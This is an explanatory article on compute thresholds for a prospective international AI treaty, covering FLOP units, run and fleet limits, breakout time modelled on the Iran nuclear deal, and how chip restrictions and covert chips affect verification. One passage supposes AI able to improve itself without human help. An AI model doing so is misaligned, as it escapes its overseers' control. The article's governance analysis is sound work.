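# Compute thresholds in an international AI treaty: breakout time, fleet-size limits and headroom

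## Chips, training runs and the kinds of limit a treaty can set

A compute threshold in an international AI treaty is an agreed limit on either the computing that may go into an AI system or the computing equipment a state may keep. It is usually meant to hold back artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task. No such treaty exists, but several groups have drafted one. Their drafts rely on some basic facts about how companies build AI systems.

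### Chips, operations and training

An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply and add large tables of numbers, doing thousands of sums at once. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and both building and running it consist mostly of this arithmetic. An ordinary processor could do the same sums, but far too slowly to be useful. Most treaty drafts use Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, as their reference chip. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group.

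A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic calculation. FLOP measure an amount of computing, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the two to a car journey. The operations a chip has performed are the distance travelled, its rate is the car's speed, and the peak rate in the manufacturer's specification is the car's top speed. The distinction matters for treaties because a rule about a model is set in FLOP, while a rule about a building full of chips is set in FLOP/s. Converting between them requires knowing how long the chips run.

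To add up chips of different makes, Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which they define as 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. No training run reaches that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of that peak a run achieves is its utilisation. A reasonable working figure is 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per H100e, or about 40% utilisation.

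As an illustration (the sum comes from none of the proposals), take a state with 10,000 H100e that trains a single model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10,000 × 4×10^14 FLOP/s × 8.64×10^6 s ≈ 3.5×10^25 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. The same 10,000 chips could have done that much computation in about two months.

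Developers use chips to train a model, in two stages, and to run it. In pre-training, they start with untrained weights and adjust them using a very large, general body of data. Post-training is any later adjustment of the weights, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the good attempts. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a person's question, which leaves the weights unchanged.

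Training a model takes far more compute than a single inference step. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took 3×10^23 FLOP to train and 3×10^11 FLOP for each inference step, which yields roughly one word. Training therefore used as much compute as a trillion such steps. But a popular service runs a trillion steps quickly, and over a model's life inference can exceed training by several orders of magnitude. So on any given day a country may be using most of its AI chips to answer customers' questions. Much of the difficulty in designing a compute limit arises because someone could reassign largely the same chips to train a new model.

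There is also no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act adds fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The choice hardly mattered when fine-tuning typically took under 1% as much compute as the original training, as Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023. Developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, so under a narrow definition a developer could stop just short of the limit, declare the model finished and carry on training it as "post-training". Scher and colleagues deal with this partly by giving post-training its own limit. Because chips work faster on shorter numbers, they also count either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so that switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't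 lower a developer's total.

### Why treaty designers count compute

The parties to such a treaty would fear a model's capabilities, which nobody can test before the model exists. But an inspector can estimate the training compute before a run begins, because the developer has to reserve the chips and the weeks in advance. Pistillo and colleagues add that compute can be measured rather than judged, that no developer can do without it, and that it roughly tracks performance. The last point rests on scaling laws, the observed regularity that models improve as developers increase the compute, the data and the number of weights together, though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly and unexpectedly.

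Compute is also physical, which is probably its main appeal to states that distrust each other. Unlike a program, which anyone can copy for free, a chip has to be made in a factory and kept somewhere with power. The supply chain is also narrow. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, so inspectors have something to find and count. Scher and colleagues concede, however, that locating the chips already in circulation would take intelligence agencies, police and whistleblowers working together.

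Compute is still a rough proxy for danger. Pistillo and colleagues report that techniques that developers apply after training can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so any fixed threshold becomes more permissive over time. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a threshold should be a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, not an end in itself. That seems right for a national regulator, who can then test the model. It is less helpful to a treaty designer, who needs a limit that rival governments can check without relying on each other's test results, and who will tend to rely on compute more than such a rough proxy justifies.

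### Run limits, fleet-size limits and breakout limits

A run limit caps the FLOP that may be used to train one model. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24 FLOP. This kind of limit targets the dangerous activity directly and leaves everyone free to use their chips for anything else, but it also leaves the chips in place. If the owner of the 10,000 H100e in the example above switched them from lawful uses to a single training run, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in just under three days, so a state could comply for years and then break the limit between two inspections.

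A fleet-size limit is a ceiling on the chips a state may hold, either in total or outside monitoring. Scher and colleagues apply a version of this to single clusters, so that no group of chips above 16 H100e may operate outside a monitored facility. At the useful rate assumed here, 16 H100e would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They intend the cap on unmonitored operations per second to make an illegal run impractically slow. Because the rule limits each cluster rather than the country's total, an evader might try to link many small clusters over a network. To prevent that, their draft counts chips as one cluster if they sit in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second or work on a task together.

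A cap on the number of chips does not limit how long they run, though, and any fleet can reach any number of FLOP given enough time. Whether 10,000 chips are harmless or alarming therefore depends on how much computing the forbidden system needs and how soon other states would notice. A cap on a state's total also restricts chips that serve hospitals and offices as much as chips used for training.

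A breakout limit restricts the size of a state's chip fleet according to how quickly the fleet could reach a given amount of training compute. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a state would need to produce the material for a bomb. In the AI version, the parties choose a breakout threshold, the amount of training compute that a state must be unable to gather within the warning time. The warning time is how long the other parties need to detect a violation, agree that it happened and respond. Breakout time runs from the decision to break the treaty until the state reaches the threshold, and it must be longer than the warning time. The fleet's total computing speed must therefore stay below the threshold divided by the warning time.

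Suppose the threshold were 3.5×10^25 FLOP. If states could switch all their chips to training immediately, a state with 10,000 H100e would have a breakout time of 100 days, and a state with 100,000 would have a breakout time of ten days. If the other parties needed 180 days to detect a breakout and respond, even the smaller fleet would be too large, and the treaty would have to cap fleets at about 5,500 H100e.

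The weakness of a breakout limit is that every number used to calculate it is an estimate. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent system would take, warning time depends on politics as much as on sensors, and hidden chips shorten the breakout time without being counted. A treaty with a breakout limit also still needs a run limit to define what is forbidden, because the breakout limit only restricts how fast a state could do it.

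Compute thresholds in domestic law use the same units as these treaty limits, but they trigger obligations rather than cap compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its provider then takes on additional duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting requirement at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer could lawfully exceed either threshold, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded the European one as of 2025.

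### Three proposals

Proposals for a treaty cap on compute predate the current drafts. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that states prohibit any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, because better algorithms would make them too lax. States would have to report the locations of their large concentrations of hardware but could own as much as they liked, which makes this close to a pure run limit. Miotti did foresee that a run could cross the limit quickly, and asked each state to show that it could stop a run before or immediately after that happened. This is a sensible safeguard against a reckless company, but it does nothing about a government that has decided to cheat.

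Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed treaty text so far, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto, and a technical body would carry out inspections. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. States would gather their larger clusters into monitored facilities and restrict research into better algorithms, possibly for decades. Existing chips could keep running approved models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this choice might leave breakout time too short, and that dismantling the chips and their supply chain could extend it to a decade or more. They accept the risk to keep today's AI in use, and are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough.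 Whether that optimism is justified depends largely on how many chips the monitored facilities hold, which a limit on training runs does not cap.

In Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040 without halting AI development. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which a race between AI companies ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Under Plan A, AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and capabilities rise slowly under common guardrails. The scenario also includes a deliberate regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. Larsen, Kokotajlo and their co-authors present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction of what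 governments will do. A compute limit under Plan A would work very differently from one under MIRI's draft, because the parties would have to keep breakout slow while lawful AI kept improving.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments have not agreed to anything of this kind. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI" (The Korea Times, *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump*, 2026). In Washington that same week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. But Trump also said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

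On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security Newswire, found nothing in it that legally compels the signers to change their behaviour. The accord is also a promise by companies, not an agreement between states.

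Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could not report their content or a timetable. The two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

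## Breakout time in nuclear agreements and in AI

The best-documented breakout limit underlies the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement between Iran and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, Iran then exceeded one limit after another, and the deal is effectively no longer in force. The deal's breakout calculations are still the closest thing to a worked example for an AI treaty, and critics examined them publicly for years.

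### How the negotiators got to one year

Mined uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. Power stations need uranium with roughly 3% to 5% uranium-235 and weapons need about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce either.

The calculation of Iran's breakout time starts with the material for one weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses a "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235. That comes to about 28 kg of weapons-grade metal, according to *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center. Engineers measure the effort of enriching it in separative work units (SWU). Getting one significant quantity out of natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, and American officials credited Iran's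 first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, with 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year. Both figures appear in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, by Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, and Simon Henderson. Roughly, then:

breakout time = (work for one weapon − work already stored in the stockpile) ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

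The deal allowed 5,060 IR-1s to enrich uranium. If they started from natural uranium and each managed 1 SWU a year, they would need 5,000 ÷ 5,060 years, or almost exactly one year.

The stockpile term matters because most of the work of enriching uranium for a weapon comes early. Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*, calculated that a country starting with uranium enriched to 3.4% needs only about 1,500 separative work units (SWU) to make enough for one weapon. About 70% of the enrichment work has therefore been done by the time uranium is enriched enough for power-station fuel, and about 90% by the time it reaches 20%.

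In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, published shortly before the deal, Heinonen estimated how the number of centrifuges and the size of the uranium stockpile together affect breakout time. He assumed that each centrifuge performs 1 SWU a year.

| IR-1 centrifuges running | Starting from natural uranium | Starting with low-enriched uranium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 18,000 | about 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks (full stockpile) |
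| about 9,000 | 6 to 7 months | 3 months (full stockpile) |
| 6,500 | about 9 months | 7 to 8 months (stockpile cut to 500 kg) |

To reach a one-year breakout time by cutting centrifuges alone, the negotiators would have had to cap Iran at about 1,500 machines, because a country with a full stockpile needs 1,500 SWU. The Obama administration first proposed that number, according to *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critique from the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Iran wanted to keep far more, which the negotiators could allow only by shrinking the stockpile.

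In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), a former American nuclear official compared the inputs to breakout time to sliders, since moving one up and another down can leave breakout time unchanged. The official recalled that the American team's instructions were to reach a breakout time of one year and hold it for a decade or more. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists the agreed limits. Iran would go from about 19,000 installed centrifuges to 6,104, all of them IR-1s, of which 5,060 would enrich uranium. Its low-enriched stockpile would fall from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67%. The White House estimated that these limits would lengthen breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, for at least ten years.

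The estimate was rougher than the division suggests. A weapon takes roughly 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, so starting with the permitted 300 kg would save Iran about a fifth of the work, which in theory cuts a year to nine or ten months. The official figure probably stayed at a year because it also allowed for how Iran had piped its centrifuges together. *Uranium* notes that this layout suited reactor fuel and would have produced weapons-grade material inefficiently. The one-year figure was also never a legal obligation, as the agreement does not explicitly mandate any timeline (US Congressional Research Service, 2025). Iran agreed to limits on centrifuges and kilograms of uranium, which the other side chose based on breakout time.

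### What the estimate left out

The one-year figure covered only the time needed to produce the uranium. Iran would still have had to turn the uranium gas into metal, build an explosive device around it and fit the device to a missile. When the talks ended, American intelligence estimated that these steps would also take about a year but assumed that Iran could do them while the centrifuges ran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) argues that people who confuse breakout with a finished weapon exaggerate the urgency and persuade themselves that military strikes are needed. It adds that a single untested bomb has little deterrent value, so a sensible government would want several, which would take longer.

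Leaving out secret sites, by contrast, made the breakout estimate too reassuring. The calculation assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, yet the US government thought Iran was more likely to use covert ones. The analyst Jeffrey Lewis concluded that limits on centrifuges were "a fool's errand" compared with better inspection. The Guardian's *A compromise proposal for nuclear talks with Iran* (2014) quotes Lewis and answers that monitoring sometimes fails for innocent reasons, which seems to me the right answer.

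If a country has a large capacity and a short breakout time, every monitoring glitch, such as a broken camera, is a potential emergency. A breakout time of a year gives inspectors time to find out whether the glitch is hiding a violation.

Other critics accepted the method but disputed its inputs. Heinonen and Henderson noted that the head of Iran's atomic agency had once described IR-1 output in terms that implied about 1.3 SWU a year. They thought this could cut the one-year breakout time to seven or eight months. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied that Iran had spent eight years trying to build up its stockpile and had little reason to run its centrifuges below full capacity.

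A second dispute was over how quickly Iran could return to use the roughly 13,000 centrifuges it would keep in monitored storage. The FPRI critique cited analysts who could not think of any way to disable them that would take more than six months to reverse, and a Belfer Center policy brief described 45 days as plausible. Brookings replied that Iran had needed two years to install about 11,000 machines at its fastest, and that inspectors would be very unlikely to miss a repeat. The estimates ranged from 45 days to more than two years, a wider spread than in any disagreement about the physics. They rested on guesses about how fast people could put equipment back to work, and negotiators of an AI treaty would have to make the same kind of guess about chips.

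### From centrifuges to chips

The formula applies to AI almost term for term. A chip replaces a centrifuge, and the chip's useful FLOP/s replaces the centrifuge's SWU per year. The compute needed to train the forbidden system is the breakout threshold and replaces the 5,000 SWU. The enriched stockpile corresponds to the models and algorithms a state already has, since building on them reduces the compute a developer still needs.

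In the earlier example, a fleet of 10,000 H100e and a threshold of 3.5×10^25 FLOP gave a breakout time of 100 days. If starting from an existing model saved 70% of the work, as starting from power-station fuel does for a bomb, breakout time would fall to 30 days, and restoring the 100 days would mean cutting the fleet to 3,000 H100e. The 70% is borrowed from the nuclear case as an illustration, and nobody has measured an equivalent for AI.

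Of these pairings, centrifuges and chips match best. Both are specialised machines that inspectors can count and that do civilian and forbidden work equally well. In both cases, meeting civilian demand can require enough capacity for a quick breakout. Glaser and colleagues estimated that fuelling Iran's one power reactor at home would take about 100,000 SWU a year. A plant of that size could do the enrichment for a weapon in about 18 days. The JCPOA could set its cap so low because Iran could buy reactor fuel from Russia. States in an AI treaty might likewise buy computing services from abroad, but the large powers would be giving up fleets that their companies already use every day. Chips are also quicker to reassign than centrifuges. Glaser and colleagues allowed two weeks to re-pipe the centrifuges, whereas a suitably connected data centre mostly needs different software.

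Training compute is a much worse match for enrichment work. The 5,000 SWU figure follows from physics and from a convention about how much uranium a bomb needs. Experts disagreed about whether a skilled designer could build a bomb with less than 25 kg, but a bomb was a known kind of object. The United States could also test its assumptions on its own set of IR-1 centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association, whereas no government can run a comparable test for superintelligence.

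The stockpile comparison is even weaker. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a state can dilute it or ship it abroad. A model is a file, so handing over one copy doesn't show whether others remain. Algorithms are more like Iran's engineering experience than its uranium. After 2019 Iran learned to run more advanced centrifuges, and its engineers would keep that knowledge even if the machines went back into storage. State Department officials later said that a full return to the deal's limits would no longer restore a one-year breakout time.

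### A pause defined by breakout time

An essay posted online in September 2026, shortly before the summit between Trump and Xi, proposed applying the JCPOA's method directly to AI. Its author, who admits to writing it quickly, argues that a pause should permit only models that a skilled, well-funded team would need a long time to turn into gravely dangerous ones. The author objects to freezing AI at whatever level it has reached, and to capping chips or training runs on their own. The essay defines a dangerous AI as one that could improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack on people.

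The target is a breakout time of two to three years. The author wants at least one year in practice, because governments and international bodies react slowly, and expects any estimate to be badly off. If the estimate is three times too long, a pause that aims for three years still gives a tolerable one year, but aiming for one year would give only four months, which is too little. This is a much larger allowance for error than the JCPOA's negotiators made.

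An AI pause could likewise allow more chips if it permitted only weaker models. In the essay's example, a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0, and 2N chips. The ratio is illustrative, but the tradeoff gives negotiators something to bargain over, as Iran's stockpile did. A state that cares most about computing capacity could accept weaker models in exchange for more chips. If someone published a better algorithm or released a forbidden model during the pause, the permitted model level or the permitted number of chips would come down.

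AI differs from the nuclear case in several ways. Chips are easier to control at the source than centrifuges, since centrifuge parts usually have a Western, a Chinese and a Russian supplier, while advanced chips depend on ASML, which builds only about 60 of its machines a year and has a single supplier for their optics. But the JCPOA applied to a country that had no bomb, whereas huge numbers of AI chips are already in use and poorly tracked. And enriching half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enriching the rest, while AI models already help to build their successors. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system should therefore be quicker than going from 60% to 80%. This acceleration also makes the remaining distance hard to estimate, so nobody knows how much further progress would be too much.

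The essay somewhat overstates this contrast. Enrichment also speeds up near the end, which is why a stock of 20% uranium alarmed people. But enriched uranium doesn't improve the centrifuges, while a better model raises the output of every researcher and chip that uses it.

In the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It takes about 15 months to get halfway on Gan's capability scale, but only about three more to finish. A state that paused at the halfway mark but kept its full research fleet would therefore have a breakout time of around three months. Gan chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them, and part of the acceleration comes from growth in computing. Still, the example shows why a permitted AI model that looks well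 short of dangerous capabilities might be only months away from them.

Breakout time also shrinks if the stock of AI chips keeps growing. The JCPOA largely suspended the production of new centrifuges, but Gan models a pause that stops research on stronger AI while letting computing capacity double every six months. A country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to overtake it if it started cheating when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later, even though neither side's permitted AI would have changed. The first figure would be 4.4 months if the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader. These are times to overtake a rival whose AI is frozen, but the same growth would also shorten the time to reach superintelligence.

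The essay's two-year minimum for breakout time is already hard to reach by its own figures. The essay estimates that AI is one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, and therefore suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. Deletion can push everyone back only as far as the best openly downloadable models, which the essay puts six to eight months behind. Adding that gap to the one to two years gives roughly one and a half to two and two-thirds years, so deletion alone is enough only if the more hopeful estimates are right. Most of the remaining time would have to come from cutting the number of chips.

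### Overt and covert breakout

A state can break out in the open or in secret, and the two need different limits. In an overt breakout, it trains the forbidden system on its declared chips after expelling the inspectors or leaving the treaty. In a covert breakout, it uses chips that the other parties do not know about. American officials distinguished the two in the Iran talks. A statement on The Iran Primer lists a covert pathway to a weapon separately from the pathways through the known enrichment plants and the plutonium reactor.

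Overt breakout is fast because the state can use all its machines, but it is also easier to detect. Heinonen expected the IAEA to notice an unconcealed violation within about two weeks, and a concealed one only after about three months of sampling and analysis. Covert breakout uses fewer machines but can continue for longer before it is detected. In the running example, 10,000 declared H100e reach the threshold in 100 days, while 1,000 hidden ones need 1,000 days. The hidden chips are the greater danger if the other parties would detect a violation by the declared fleet in two weeks but take three years to find the secret site. A cap on declared chips does not limit covert breakout, which depends on how many chips were left out of the count.

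Declared chips are also exposed to attack. The FPRI critique argued that Iran would never attempt a contested breakout at Natanz, its main plant, because air strikes could destroy it. Iran would instead use the smaller plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain, accepting a slower breakout in exchange for protection. *Article V*, a commentary by If Anyone Builds It on a draft AI treaty, treats this exposure as an advantage. Gathering chips in declared centres lets other parties verify that they are switched off, and makes them easier to destroy if a state persists in a violation. A treaty that relied on this exposure would need to keep chips out of hardened sites.

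The most orderly form of overt breakout is lawful withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting states leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke based this period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, so that members could respond in time if a state outside the agreement began to build one. Four months is short for a breakout limit, because a state that leaves with its fleet intact can start training on the day the notice expires. Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice and the removal of the departing state's chips. This would prevent immediate training if carried out, but a government that has decided to leave would have to cooperate in the removal.

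States could also combine the two routes. Heinonen warned that Iran might enrich uranium partway at a declared plant and finish it at a small secret one. This would be easier with AI, because a state could copy a lawful model out of a monitored data centre and continue training it on hidden chips, and no material would be missing for inspectors to notice. Heinonen also described "creep-out", in which a state gradually exceeds its limits. He believed that Iran had already done this with its stockpile under the 2013 interim agreement, while Brookings maintained that Iran had come back under the cap by each deadline. They disagreed even though inspectors were weighing the uranium.

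Secret preparation can also make an open violation more dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when the first state to defect gains the smallest advantage. Under a treaty enforced by the chips, a state that had secretly worked out how to disable the restrictions could unlock its whole fleet at once. Its rivals would notice immediately but would still have to work out how to unlock their own chips.

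## Converting a mixed fleet of chips into training-equivalent compute

The breakout calculations so far assumed that a state's chips were identical and ready to start training immediately. A real fleet includes chips from several makers. Some are in clusters built for training, while others run AI models for customers in data centres around the country. Setting a breakout limit requires a single figure for how much training the whole fleet could do.

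### The formula

Researchers have not settled on a unit for training-equivalent compute. The formula below combines three elements published separately: the H100e as a common measure of chips, the usual way of estimating training compute from hardware, and estimates of how much technical restrictions slow training. The first step is to group the chips that are under the same restriction.

training-equivalent capacity = sum over all groups of (number of H100e × use weight)

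training-equivalent compute = capacity × useful FLOP/s per H100e × time

The use weight is a number from 0 to 1. Unrestricted chips have a weight of 1. If a restriction makes a group of chips 100 times slower at training, that group has a weight of 1/100.

If a restriction of this kind slows training a hundredfold, a state with 4,000 unrestricted H100e and another 600,000 restricted to inference has a training capacity of 4,000 + 6,000 = 10,000 H100e. Like the smaller fleet in the earlier example, it could do 3.5×10^25 FLOP of training in 100 days. If the restriction slows training only tenfold, the capacity is 64,000 H100e and the breakout time falls to about 16 days. In this example, an error in the weight changes the breakout time far more than miscounting a few thousand chips would.

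### Comparing different chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds up chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei in H100-equivalents, and puts the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million. Such a conversion is easy if it compares only peak speed on 16-bit numbers. But developers can also train on numbers with fewer bits, and some chips gain more from this than others.

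Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that halving the length of the numbers typically doubles a chip's speed. They also report that shorter numbers reduce capability very little when the operation count stays the same, so they recommend counting every operation equally. A fleet with a breakout time of 100 days on 16-bit numbers might therefore need only about 50 days on 8-bit ones. MIRI's draft guards against this in its run limit by counting raw operations when they give the higher total. But it defines the H100e by the 16-bit rate, so a treaty that adopted both rules would measure the threshold in one unit and the fleet in another.

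The choice of format also changes how chips compare with each other. Suppose a new chip does 16-bit work twice as fast as an H100 and can also train on 4-bit numbers, a format the H100 lacks. The new chip counts as two H100e at 16 bits, but as four if each chip uses its fastest format. IFP, an American think tank, faced the same problem when it estimated the computing advantage the United States would keep over China if it allowed unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200. Its estimates ranged from 1.2-fold to 6.7-fold, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit numbers.

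Peak speed also leaves out memory. IFP describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, so the two count the same in H100e even though the H200 is better at tasks that need a lot of memory. Comparing memory speeds too would only partly help. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai* notes that the usual measure covers memory outside the processor, whereas Groq and Cerebras build memory into their processors. It adds that each operation on some unusual designs does more work per unit of data than an operation on a conventional AI chip.

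Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during a large training run, so a poorly networked chip contributes less to training than its peak speed implies. A treaty could adjust for this in either the utilisation figure or the use weight, but adjusting both would count the effect twice.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between uses, along with the ratios they used to convert between chips. A treaty could fix those ratios in an annex. Each state would presumably bargain for ratios that favored its own chips, but they would at least be arguing about a short public list.

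### Utilisation

Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilisation for training language models. At 20%, the fleet of 10,000 H100e would take about 205 days to do 3.5×10^25 FLOP, and at 60% it would take about 68 days. The figure of 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per H100e corresponds to about 40% utilisation, the middle of that range.

A state's past utilisation is a poor guide to what it could achieve during a violation, because a state planning one has good reason to look inefficient beforehand. It is prudent to assume the best utilisation a skilled team could achieve. With 180 days of warning time, raising the assumed utilisation from 40% to 60% would cut the earlier fleet cap from about 5,500 H100e to about 3,800.

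For a declared run, inspectors can check the hardware estimate against a second method, which uses the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to run the token through the model and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6%. Hardware-based and model-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across the 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough to make both.

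That is good agreement for this subject. But the second method requires the number of weights and the size of the training data, which companies guard closely, and it only works on a model that already exists. A breakout limit has to cover a training run that has not started, so it depends on the hardware estimate.

### What counts as training

Erben and colleagues suggest counting everything by default and allowing exceptions. A computation counts if it directly updates the weights of the final model, or if it produces material that is used for those updates and depends on the model's current state.

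Erben and colleagues need the second test because in reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task, called rollouts, are themselves inference. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. A rule that counted only the weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the computing. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the program itself.

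Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company logs rollouts as internal inference, and they count as capabilities work only when someone classifies the entries. The scheme also separately identifies customer conversations that the company later trains on, which account for 2% of compute in the sample disclosure. Serving those customers looks like ordinary inference at the time and becomes part of training only afterwards.

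This creates a problem for use weights, because a state could use a large inference fleet to generate rollouts and a much smaller group of chips to update the model. If most of the work in a forbidden run were rollouts, as in AlphaGo Zero, a rule that allowed only inference would still permit most of that work. A low weight for inference chips is justified only if the restrictions also control which models those chips run and prevent the state from loading updated ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* expresses doubt that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would be enough to stop covert development.

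It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute because developers can reuse the data for other models and an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote it. They admit that the exclusion is hard to reconcile with recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, which counts this compute.

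The exclusion is tolerable in a law that triggers extra scrutiny, but under a treaty, a state could spend years lawfully generating data on its inference chips and then train on that data after breaking out. In the comparison with Iran, the data would correspond to enriched uranium, since both are produced before breakout. If the parties didn't count the compute used to generate it, they would have to set a lower breakout threshold to compensate.

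Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute. They reason that 20% is within the error of the estimates and that legal thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. But a government that intended to cheat would plan to use the whole 20%.

### How restrictions could keep chips on inference

When thousands of chips train one model, they repeatedly exchange gradients, the lists of corrections for the model's weights. Inference needs much less traffic, because questions and answers are each only a few thousand tokens. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest exploiting this difference by building groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would take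 only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see any code.

The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter version in Plan A. Data centres typically connect their racks of chips through two networks. A fast one carries gradients and other large transfers, and another carries questions and answers. Plan A would physically remove the fast network.

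In the summer of 2026, a writer who disclaims expertise posted an online assessment of how much each of Plan A's methods would slow training, with a target of 1,000-fold. That figure comes from Plan A's estimate that hidden chips might make up as little as 0.1% of the world's computing, the optimistic end of its range. If the other 99.9% trained 1,000 times more slowly, it would be worth about as much for training as the hidden chips. Slowing it further would gain little, because the hidden chips would then provide most of the remaining training capacity. If more chips were hidden, a smaller slowdown would make the two equal, but the world would be less safe.

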